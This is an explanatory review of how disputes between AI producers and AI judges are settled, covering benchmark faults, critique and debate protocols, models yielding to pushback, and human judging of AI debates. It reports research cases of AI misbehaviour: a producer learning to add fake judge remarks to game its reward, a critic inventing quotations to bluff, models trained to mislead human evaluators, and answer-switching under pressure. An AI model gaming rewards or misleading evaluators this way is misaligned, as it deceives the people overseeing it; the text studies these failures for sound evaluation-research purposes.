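Faults like these can make a good judge look bad. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and colleagues on BigCodeBench, the judge appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. They traced the increase to faulty instructions and tests. A developer who used those tests to estimate the judge's false acceptance rate would have distrusted the judge because of these faults.

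An answer can be right even if it is still marked wrong after the benchmark is repaired. For the task about dates, Elasky and colleagues changed the instructions to match the test, so a program that returns ten dates is still wrong under the new version. But it was right under the instructions its author received. A developer settling a dispute should judge the answer by the original instructions and decide separately how to repair the task.

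The audit also missed faults on its first pass. It initially judged 494 tasks fair, but a second review led to changes in 122 of them, mostly because their tests were too weak. The second review excluded another four because their instructions had two readings that led to opposite verdicts and no small change could fix them. Elasky and colleagues accepted a new test only if the reference solution passed it. This prevents many new bugs, but if the reference solution is wrong, the corrected tests will still accept it.

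OpenAI found similar problems in 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks that are scored by automated tests. Of the 138 tasks that models often failed, at least 59.4% had flawed tests. The share across the whole benchmark could be much lower, because good models keep failing tasks with broken tests. It would be about 16% if the other 362 tasks had no flaws. The 59.4% figure is probably more relevant to someone handling disputes, since a capable producer that stands by a rejected program is likely to be working on one of the often-failed tasks. Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research organization, had to correct its FrontierMath benchmark even though experts had written the problems.

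### Why these splits may not apply elsewhere

The way researchers choose cases can determine which side looks worse. Saldivar and Slivinski reviewed the nine conflicts in which Theoria had released an answer that the key rejected. There were many more conflicts of the opposite kind. Theoria withheld 80 answers, and in 58 of those cases its solver's answer matched the key. The whole set therefore looks like this:

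| | Key accepts the answer | Key rejects the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoria releases the answer | 96 | 9 |
| Theoria withholds the answer | 58 | 22 |

The panel examined 9 of 67 conflicts. Most of the 58 withheld answers were probably right, and withheld only because Theoria couldn't justify every step. But if Theoria withheld an answer because the solver had made the same mistake as the author of the key, nobody would have noticed.

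Theoria's decision to release or withhold an answer is also the closest thing to an explicit self-assessment in any of these audits, though several models make the decision together and the system can withhold an answer it has no particular reason to doubt. Nobody asked the model that wrote the proofs whether they were correct, or the customer-service agents whether they had followed the policy. The debaters in BigCodeBench defended their programs, but that was their task. So for disputes in which the producer has stated its own view, the published evidence consists of nine cases, only three of which have a clear winner. The other audits show how reliable judges, keys and tests are when they reject an answer, but a developer still has to estimate how much evidence the producer's endorsement adds.

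The models that settle disputes also make mistakes. Saldivar and Slivinski measured this on 95 proofs, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5, with web search, caught 83% of the errors when it judged each proof as a whole. It caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors but only 20 of 32 hidden assumptions, meaning unstated assumptions a proof relies on. When it checked the proofs step by step in Theoria's format, it caught 29 of the 32. GPT-5.5 also settled the disputes over Olympiad proofs, where it graded whole proofs. If it missed hidden assumptions there too, it will sometimes have agreed with whichever side accepted a flawed proof.

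A model that settles disputes may make the same mistakes as one of the parties. This is more likely for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three proof judges, because it comes from the same developer as GPT-5.5. Theoria's step checks ran on Claude Opus in at least one of the paper's experiments, and Claude models cast half of the votes on its disputed answers.

Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. Yu and colleagues wrote their checking program from the policy and still left out the rule against refunds to a different card. They discovered the omission only because a judge with many faults disagreed. An expert who misreads part of a marking scheme will make the same mistake in every case that depends on that part, so having the same expert review more cases won't reveal it. Another expert might notice the mistake, and so might a judge that gives reasons someone can check.

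### How to run an adjudication

The expert shouldn't know who made which claim. Replacing names with A and B is only a start, because the wording can reveal the source. In the dispute over the program that builds a tree, "I am confident in the correctness of this solution" obviously comes from the author. A developer can restate both claims in neutral words:

> Two reviewers disagree about this program. Reviewer A claims that it gives a valid result for every allowed input. Reviewer B claims that for n = 3 and s = 3 it prints a tree, although no such tree exists. Who is right? Choose A, B, neither, "the problem supports both" or "can't tell", and name the input or line that decided it.

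If an expert knows that the producer endorsed and the judge rejected every answer in the set, the expert can still infer that the favorable claim is the producer's. Mixing in cases that the producer doubted and the judge accepted prevents this, because in those cases the favorable claim is the judge's. The developer should also vary which claim appears as A, since both people and models may favor the first one they read.

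It is safer to have the expert judge the answer before seeing either claim, and then again afterward. A persuasive but false objection can't influence the first verdict. The second lets the expert use a specific counterexample, which can be hard to find but easy to confirm. The smaller model in the tree dispute, for example, accepted the faulty program when it saw the program alone. If the expert's verdict changes, the developer should record which evidence changed it.

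The answer "neither" covers a judge that rejects a wrong program because of a bug it doesn't have. The rejection is correct, but a model trained on the judge's explanation would learn something false. "The problem supports both" means that someone should rewrite the question or the policy, while "can't tell" means that the case needs more time or a different expert. An audit that forced a choice between the two sides would have counted the policy study's 43 disputes about interpretation as wins for one side or the other.

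A developer can also ask for a verdict and a note on how close it was. Lim and Neo (2026) did this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, which tested whether coding agents do more than users have asked. Their judge had to decide whether the behavior occurred, and could mark a positive verdict as a tough call when the agent's action was close to the limit of what the user had authorized. The judge could also answer "unsure" to a separate question about whether the agent suspected it was being tested. It did so in 5 of 900 cases and never answered "yes". If the only options had been "yes" and "no", those five cases would have been indistinguishable from clear ones.

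The expert who settles a dispute needs the same rules as the people or models whose verdicts are in dispute, including any marking scheme, and a scale that allows partial credit. If the scale runs from 0 to 7 but the expert can use only four of the grades, some disputes will remain unclear however capable the expert is. For code, the expert should run the disputed input rather than rely on anyone's account of what the program does.

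Disputes are worth grouping by the rule they depend on before every case goes to an expert. The 43 disputes about interpretation depended on two questions, whether one "yes" can cover several changes and how to treat the requirement to list the details of those changes first. Whoever is responsible for the policy could settle 24 disputes with a single answer to the first question. Answering the second would settle fewer immediately, because someone would still have to read each conversation to see what the agent had listed.

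Two experts should independently review some of the same cases. Suppose that two experts review 40 disputes and choose the same side in 34 of them, or 85%. If each makes mistakes at the same rate *e*, independently of the other, and there are only two possible verdicts, then

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 85% implies that each expert is wrong about 8% of the time, though with only 40 cases, anything from about 4% to 18% is plausible. Errors of this size pull a lopsided result toward 50%. If the judge is actually wrong in 90% of disputes, an expert with an 8% error rate would find it wrong in about 84%. This estimate doesn't account for mistakes that the experts share, so they should preferably not be colleagues who wrote the rules together.

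The developer also has to decide how many disputes to review. About 100 clear verdicts are enough to estimate the judge's share of mistakes to within ten percentage points. Disputes that end in "the problem supports both" or "can't tell" don't count toward that number, so if 40% end that way, the experts will have to review about 160.

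## Letting the producer argue back before an AI judge

Fewer disputes would need an expert if the AI judge made fewer mistakes, and showing it arguments from both sides might help. The producer can explain why its answer is right, and a critic can point out a flaw that the judge has missed. Elasky and colleagues gave the same judge the same answers with more and more argument attached, to test how much each added speech improves the verdicts.

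### One program, four versions of the trial

Their four protocols differ only in what the judge reads besides the problem. The program that builds a tree, which is wrong about the smallest possible total, shows what each one adds:

1. The judge reads only the program. It wrongly accepted the tree program.
2. The judge also reads speeches in which the producer defends the program, and nobody argues against it. This is a consultancy.
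3. The judge reads the program and a critic's written assessment, but no speeches. The critic may agree or disagree with the program. It endorsed the tree program after five checks, one of which was itself wrong. A tree with two points always has a total of 3, but the critic expected the program to print a tree for a total of 2, and recorded the result as a match.
4. The judge reads the program, the assessment and two rounds of speeches from both sides. This is a full debate. Both sides write each round's speeches at the same time, so the producer can respond to the critic's first speech only in its second.

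In the debate over the tree program, the producer used its second speech to rebut the doubts in the critic's working notes. It argued that programming contests generally ask only for totals that some tree can reach, and that the judge should give more weight to the main algorithm than to unusual inputs. The first claim is false, because one of the problem's own samples has four points and a required total of 42, which no tree can reach. The judge correctly rejected the program, but the rebuttal had given it no true information to use.

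### What the critique added

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1, which counts mistakes about right and wrong answers separately. For right answers, the score is

F1 = 2 × right answers accepted / (2 × right answers accepted + false acceptances + false rejections)

The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way, with "wrong answers rejected" replacing "right answers accepted" in both places. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Plain accuracy would make a lenient judge look better than it is. If the producer is right 74% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is also right 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.42 because it scores zero on wrong answers.

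These results cover 976–988 programming problems, with Qwen3.5-122B as producer and critic and Qwen3.5-35B as judge. The costs don't include writing the program.

| | Program alone | With defense | With critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False acceptances, share of all verdicts | 17.0% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| False rejections, share of all verdicts | 4.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
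| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Cost per program | 1.6 cents | 3.5 cents | 2.1 cents | 5.9 cents |

The critique halved the false acceptances, while the producer's defense made little difference. The full debate cost almost three times as much as the critique alone and did no better. The judge's overall error rate fell from 19.5% with the one-sided defense to 12.1% with the full debate, a smaller change than the 14-point gain in macro-F1 suggests.

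The other four pairings of models gave mixed results. In each pairing, the same model served as producer and critic. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

| Producer and critic | Judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain, full debate over defense | False acceptances, defense → debate | Same verdict with critique alone and full debate |
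| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% | 86.6% |

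Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, but with only 120 puzzles, the gains could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 points. In the last two, a gain of more than 3 to 5 points would probably have shown up.

The gain from debate also depends on how good the judge is without help. The original instructions told the Qwen judge to treat the producer's defense as biased and to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and two similar instructions, the judge did better on programs that came with only a defense, and the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, which is the safer estimate. With the larger Qwen model as judge and the simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be chance. A critique still raised that judge's macro-F1 by about six points over the program alone, so a critique can help even when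 critic and judge are the same model.

Having more text to read doesn't explain the judge's improvement. In a preliminary test, a second producer wrote and defended its own solution to each problem, so the judge read two one-sided defenses. This made no clear difference to the judge in the larger Qwen pairing, and the judge in the smaller pairing did worse.

A producer's defense on its own mainly makes the judge more likely to accept the answer. On the puzzles, it reduced Opus 4.5's false rejections from 21.0% of all verdicts to 2.5%, because a correct rule is easier to recognize once someone has explained it. The judge made fewer mistakes overall, but its false acceptances, which reward wrong answers, rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

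### Why the speeches changed so little

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with the critique alone as with the full debate in 94–99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, adding the speeches changed 36 of 976 verdicts, 22 toward acceptance and 14 toward rejection, and raised the error rate by 0.8 points. This comparison adds speeches from both sides, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the producer's reply. A misleading second speech from the critic could cancel out a useful rebuttal, but large effects that cancel are unlikely because so few verdicts changed in either direction.

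A likely reason is that the critics rarely objected to correct answers, which is when a rebuttal is most useful. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic objected to 22.7% of all programs, and only about one in seven of those programs was correct. On the puzzles, fewer than one in ten objections were mistaken. The critics more often erred by endorsing wrong answers, which left the producer with no objection to rebut.

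The critic did raise some false objections, and the producer sometimes had a good reply. In a problem called "The Tournament", the critic traced a correct program by hand and forgot that one counter goes down at the end of each step, so it predicted an output of −1 where the program prints 3. The producer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated its trace. In one of the puzzles, the critic misread a 6 in the producer's grid as a 7, and kept insisting on the 7 after the producer quoted the row. In both cases, a judge that checked the critic's claim against the program or the grid could find the mistake without a rebuttal.

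The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, was in the pairing where rebuttals had the most errors to correct, since about a third of the critic's objections were to correct programs. Its verdicts did change more often: the speeches moved 104 of 988 from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way. False rejections fell from 11.4% of all verdicts to 7.5%, but false acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The speeches made this judge more lenient but no better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

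### Two conditions for a useful critique

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

The gpt-oss pairing failed the first condition because its critic endorsed wrong programs in 17.3% of all cases, while its judge, reading the program alone, accepted wrong ones in 13.0%. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's figure was 7.2% and the judge's was 17.0%, so the judge could learn from the critic. Models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so this advantage doesn't predict which pairings gained from debate.

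To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program. The three judges that benefited from debate had done some checking in at least 78% of their correct verdicts under every protocol. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of its correct verdicts after a one-sided defense, but in only 31% after a full debate and 16% after a critique alone. It apparently relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking. No person has validated these labels, though a drop from 82% to 16% is probably too large to be a labeling error.

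For example, the gpt-oss judge wrongly accepted the producer's program for a problem called "Blocked Points" with 99% confidence. The program prints 4 when the input is 0, but the correct output is 1. The critic named this input in its last speech but misstated what the program prints. The judge then drew up a table in which the program had a special case for 0 and printed 1, although the program has no such case.

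Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The pairings that gained also used the more capable models, which might explain part of the difference. Still, a developer can easily test both conditions before running any debates, using the labeled answers already needed for calibration. On those answers, the critic's macro-F1 should be clearly higher than the unaided judge's, and a sample of the judge's explanations should contain checks that the critic hadn't already done.

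### When the producer trains on the verdicts

All of this concerns models that don't change between cases. If a developer uses the verdicts as rewards in training, the producer and the critic both learn what persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) means training a model on another model's verdicts, and reward hacking means earning those rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

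A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to be both producer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. It voted eight times on whether the producer's final answer was correct, and the producer's reward was the share of votes in its favor. The critic received the rest, so a 6–2 vote for the producer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy was measured against an answer key, which didn't affect the rewards.

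Without a critic, the producer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add fake judge's remarks to its solutions, and did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the answer key itself. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. The more useful result may be that accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

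Adding a rebuttal brought no further advantage in preliminary experiments with this judge, whose verdicts already remained reliable. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, training with a critique and a rebuttal produced the most reliable verdicts and the most accurate producer, followed by training with a critique alone and then with no critique. With the rebuttal, the producer became nearly as accurate as one trained with a critique and the standard judge.

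The arguments were often bad. Against the weakened judge, the critic mainly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the producer had misread the problem. The producer's rebuttals grew aggressive, with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. The rebuttal may have helped by exposing some of the bluffs, or because having the last word offset the critic's advantage regardless of what the reply contained. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

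Length limits were also necessary. In early experiments without them, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

Telling the critic to be fair had no lasting effect. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely did, because its reward rose only when the judge rejected the answer. When the researchers told the producer to give wrong answers, it also learned to ignore its instructions during training, because correct answers were an easier way to win.

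Kenton and colleagues describe two related studies that also suggest training the critic can go wrong or achieve little. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models to debate mathematics problems and found that the producer became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several speeches and keeping the best one. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's best speech added little more.

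### Why the two experiments differ

Elasky and colleagues measured whether a judge reaches the right verdict about a finished answer, while Kenton and colleagues measured what happens to a producer after many rounds of such verdicts. A rebuttal that barely changes the judge's immediate verdicts could still matter in training if it keeps the critic from being rewarded for a bluff, because a rewarded critic would repeat and refine the bluff.

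The critics also had different incentives. The untrained critic could agree with the producer and was told it would lose if it objected to a correct answer. It therefore made few false objections, so a rebuttal had little to correct. The trained critic got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one, and it learned to bluff. How much a rebuttal helps probably depends on how often the critic's objections are false, which a developer can measure on labeled answers.

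The findings on judge strength are harder to reconcile. The weakened Gemini judge benefited from rebuttals, but Qwen3-4B only became more lenient. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the Gemini judge was a fairly capable model without time to reason, and could still recognize a specific correction when a rebuttal supplied it.

The test on finished answers is closer to the situation of a developer who has to settle disputes about existing answers, and it supports using one critique and no speeches. That advice may not carry over to training. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside the producer was no better than no critic at all, and neither was a debate that could end in a draw. An untrained critic that was free to agree worked well for Elasky and colleagues, but a producer might learn to get around it during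 training.

### A reply is not the same as an argument

In these experiments, the judge read all the arguments before it ruled. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that most models change their minds too easily if they rule first and then receive the producer's objection as a follow-up message.

Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and each answer was paired with a conflicting one from another model. About half of the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the conflicting answer was right. The model that gave the original answer then received the other model's full reasoning, either as a user's reply in the same conversation or next to its own answer in a new prompt that asked which of the two was more accurate.

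On average, models abandoned a right answer in 45% of cases when the counterargument came as a reply and in 31% when it appeared side by side with their own. For wrong answers, the figures were 66% and 56%. The difference was especially large for Llama 3.3 70B, which abandoned 80% of its right answers after a reply and 43% in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4.1 abandoned 24% and 13%. GPT-4o mini was the exception and switched answers less often after a reply. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

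How much this matters depends on how often the judge was right at first. Suppose a judge behaves like the average model in this experiment and was right in 56% of disputes, as in the earlier invented example. If the developer reopens every dispute, the judge ends up right in about 60% of them when the argument comes as a reply and 63% when the two positions appear side by side. But if the judge was right in 80% of disputes at first, reopening them lowers this to 57% and 66% respectively. An appeal can only improve a good judge's verdicts if the judge is much better than these models at recognizing a bad argument.

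In the experiment, the model's first position was its own answer rather than a verdict on someone else's, so the numbers may differ for a real judge. The remedy is still easy to apply. A developer can put the critique and the rebuttal into one prompt and send it to the judge in a new conversation, without mentioning that the judge has already ruled.

The wording of a reply mattered as much as its content. Models abandoned 76% of their right answers when the reply was "The answer should be C", but only 16% when a formal message asked them to assess the answer C. Neither message gave any reasons. Some models may have read the first message as an instruction, but a judge could make the same mistake. The capital letters and accusations that Kenton and colleagues saw in trained rebuttals could therefore persuade a judge for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

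### Whether standing firm means anything

A developer can also use a rebuttal as evidence without letting a judge read it. The developer shows the producer the objection and records whether the producer stands by its answer. This is informative only if producers stand by right answers more often than wrong ones. If they stand by a share *h* of right answers and a share *k* of wrong ones, then standing by an answer multiplies the odds that it is wrong by k/h, and giving it up multiplies them by (1 − k)/(1 − h).

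Kim and Khashabi's results give a rough idea of both shares. The table applies them to the example in which 56% of the answers that the producer endorses and the judge rejects are wrong. Here, "giving in" means switching to the answer in the objection.

| Objection | Right producers that stand firm | Wrong producers that stand firm | Chance of being wrong after standing firm | Chance of being wrong after giving in |
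| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal, answer only | 84% | 68% | 51% | 71% |
| Formal, with full reasoning | 55% | 34% | 44% | 65% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 58% | 36% | 44% | 66% |
| "The answer should be C." | 24% | 7% | 27% | 61% |

Most of these reactions move the estimate by 15 points or less. A producer standing firm against the bluntest message is the strongest evidence in the table, but only about one in seven would do so. The table may also overstate how well the method works, because every wrong producer in the experiment faced an objection that named the right answer. A real judge often knows only that something is wrong, or objects to the wrong thing.

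Smaller models give in even when the objection names no other answer. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trivia questions, then pushed back with messages such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases. When it was wrong, they switched to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0%. The second pair of figures understates how often the models gave up a wrong answer, because it leaves out switches to another wrong answer.

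The two models were sensitive to different kinds of pressure. Simple doubt made Qwen2.5-1.5B abandon half of its right answers for wrong ones, compared with 38% for Llama-3.2-1B. Telling the model that its answer was upsetting made Qwen abandon 38% and Llama 52%. A developer therefore has to estimate *h* and *k* with the same producer and the same wording that the real disputes will use. The method of counting concessions also matters. A program that only searched each reply for the original answer underestimated the concession rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains that answer.

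In a formal debate like the one over the tree program, the judge learns nothing from the producer standing firm, because the producer isn't allowed to switch positions. In the training experiments, the producer could concede but would have lost its reward by doing so. In both cases *h* and *k* are close to 100%, so only the content of the rebuttal can help the judge.

### Contesting one objection at a time

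Rebuttals look more useful in a system that lets the defending side concede. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for weaknesses in scientific papers. Several reviewer models each list possible weaknesses in one aspect of the paper, such as its statistics. For each criticism, an author model must then rate whether it is fully valid, partly valid or invalid, and rate the evidence for it in the paper. The two sides can argue for up to three rounds, and then the system discards criticisms with too little support.

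On average, about 40% of the criticisms survived. For a paper on language models for antibodies, 14 of the reviewers' 36 criticisms remained. One discarded criticism was that the researchers hadn't tried other training methods, although they had explained and tested their choice in the paper. When Zou and colleagues removed the author model, the system's F1 score fell from 50.2 to 45.2, a larger drop than when they removed any other part.

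This F1 score measures how closely the list of weaknesses matches those that human reviewers wrote and senior reviewers confirmed, not how often a judge's verdict is right. The author model also hadn't written the paper, so it had no earlier answer to defend. And a single check of each criticism, without any exchange, might have removed just as many bad ones. But the result fits the explanation that rebuttals help more when there are many false objections, since models that each have to find weaknesses in one aspect of a paper will produce many of them.

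A developer can borrow the format for disputes about a producer's answer. The question should name one objection, allow the producer to agree with it and ask for something that another party can verify:

> Someone claims that this program prints a tree for n = 3 and s = 3, although no such tree exists. Trace the program on that input. Is the claim right, partly right or wrong? Answer in at most 100 words and name the line that decides it.

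The developer should ask the question in a new conversation, as with any other self-assessment, and only when the critic has objected to an answer the producer originally endorsed. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic objected to fewer than a quarter of the programs, so this would add little computation. If the producer points to a line that refutes the objection, the judge or an expert can check that line. If the producer agrees with the objection, the developer has a reason to uphold the rejection, as long as the producer doesn't also agree with false objections to programs known to be correct.

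## Letting the producer argue back before a person

An expert settling a dispute could also read the producer's defense before deciding. A good defense may save the expert a search, but a persuasive defense of a wrong answer may talk the expert out of a correct verdict. Results with AI judges are a poor guide to which happens more often with people, because people and AI judges can respond quite differently to the same kind of debate.

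### What people gained from a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the decisions of 507 people who chose between two statements about science or technology. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Participants chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again.

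In the debate condition, two copies of the model each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one statement, and the participant could question the copy. That statement was false in half of the prepared sessions.

| | Debate | One-sided defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before the arguments | 41.3% | 51.25% |
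| Right after the arguments | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The one-sided defense changed more minds than the debate did, but about as many for the worse as for the better. It also raised confidence the most. This condition is the closest to letting a producer defend its own answer. In the earlier invented example, 44% of the answers that the producer endorses and the judge rejects are right, so a producer defending them would be wrong about as often as this consultant was.

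The 16-point gain from debate was statistically significant, but it probably overstates the effect. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so even a second round of guessing would have tended to raise its score, and its final result of 53 right answers out of 92 could still be luck. Two other groups, totaling 232 people, read the same kind of debate and answered again before starting a discussion. Across all three groups, accuracy rose by about ten points, from 48% to 59%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

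People therefore seem to do better with two opposing advocates than with one. But Carro and colleagues had no condition in which participants read only a critique, so it is unclear whether people need the producer's half of the exchange. For AI judges, a critique alone worked about as well as a full debate, and the same could be true of people.

The participants were also not experts. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that few people know well, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and told them not to look anything up. The participants could therefore compare the arguments but not check them. An expert might gain less from a debate, having already found the flaw, or more, because an expert can tell which claims are true. Participants who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more than the others, which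 may suggest that experts would gain less, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The rules may also have made the false side easier to beat. Each debater had to stay consistent with a general position, so the one defending the false statement about American policy had to deny that reliable supersonic airliners existed, while its opponent could cite Concorde. A producer defending a faulty program does not have to stay consistent with a general position.

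### Beliefs, confidence and group decisions

Participants' earlier beliefs had a large effect on their verdicts. Before reading anything, they had said which of two general statements they believed, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist. Among those who held the false general belief, the debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement afterward. Among those who held the true one, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Rahman and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 with claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people tend to have firmer opinions. Their human judges gained less from debate, though they also started from a higher accuracy. The judge's verdict could create a similar prior belief in an expert settling a dispute, which is a reason not to show it to the expert first.

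After a debate, confident verdicts were more likely to be right. In a larger sample that included people who later took part in discussions, 61% of all post-debate verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the others to a second person. This would probably not work after a one-sided defense, which raised confidence without raising accuracy.

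Combining several people's verdicts may also help. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from participants who had read the same debate. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident votes counted for more. Discussing a debate in a chat room did not make participants more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same material. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. One plausible explanation is that the larger models, unlike the people, already knew most of the facts and so had little to learn from a debate.

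Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels, with instructions that gave some members a true general belief and others a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority gave up 25.8% of their right answers and 17.7% of their wrong ones. In panels of seven copies, they gave up 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed when the panels contained different models. In mixed panels of seven, minority members gave up 11.1% of their right answers and 27.8% of their wrong ones. The different models also played characters with different backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

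There is no evidence here that human panels behave this way, but a developer who sends a dispute to several experts loses nothing by collecting their verdicts before they discuss it.

### What the debaters knew that the judge didn't

Earlier human studies of debate had mixed results, which seem to depend on who had the evidence. As Carro and colleagues recount, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about long passages. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate produced more accurate verdicts than one-sided advocacy. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models helped human judges under similar conditions, and helped more when the debaters had been optimized for persuasiveness.

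Debaters have something useful to contribute when a text is hidden from the judge. In this kind of experiment, they can quote the text and the software confirms that the quotation is genuine, so the judge learns facts even from a biased advocate. An opponent can also bring up what the first advocate left out. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many of the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' one-sided sessions arose because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence.

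The participants in the 2026 experiment could see all the text, but they knew so little about the subjects that the debaters were still telling them things they didn't know. An expert reviewing a program, by contrast, has the whole program in front of them, so a defense can direct their attention to a line but can't reveal anything new.

A producer is more likely to add useful information if it worked as an agent, running commands and reading files that the expert never saw. It may have found, for instance, that a check that seems to be missing is in another file. The developer should then show the expert the file or the command's output, not just the producer's description of it, so that the expert can use the information without having to trust the producer.

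### Defenses that persuade without informing

The main argument against letting a producer defend itself is that models may learn to sound right instead of being right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models with rewards that imitated human approval, then paid people to judge the results. On reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers and could see both the passage and the model's argument. On programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

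The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. In the two reading experiments, evaluators accepted 41% and 47% of wrong answers before training, and 65% and 70% afterward. For wrong programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators were wrong in 58.5% of all cases, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models invented more convincing statistics and quotations, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

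How far this applies to ordinary training is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to this failure. They report that after they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, training raised accuracy above 70% and no longer led the model to exploit its reward. They tracked rewards and accuracy during training, not the verdicts of new human evaluators. In a version posted on LessWrong, they say they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

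The bugs matter more for explaining how such a model comes about than for what happened when people judged it. Evaluators who had the passage and earned more for correct verdicts still accepted more wrong answers from the model after training, and they spent about as much time on them as before.

An expert's opinion of a defense is also a poor measure of its value. In an experiment described in *RLHS* (2025), people used AI advice in a marketplace, and their satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback fell significantly once they learned how their choices had turned out. Experts could likewise find a defense helpful at the time and learn only later that it had misled them.

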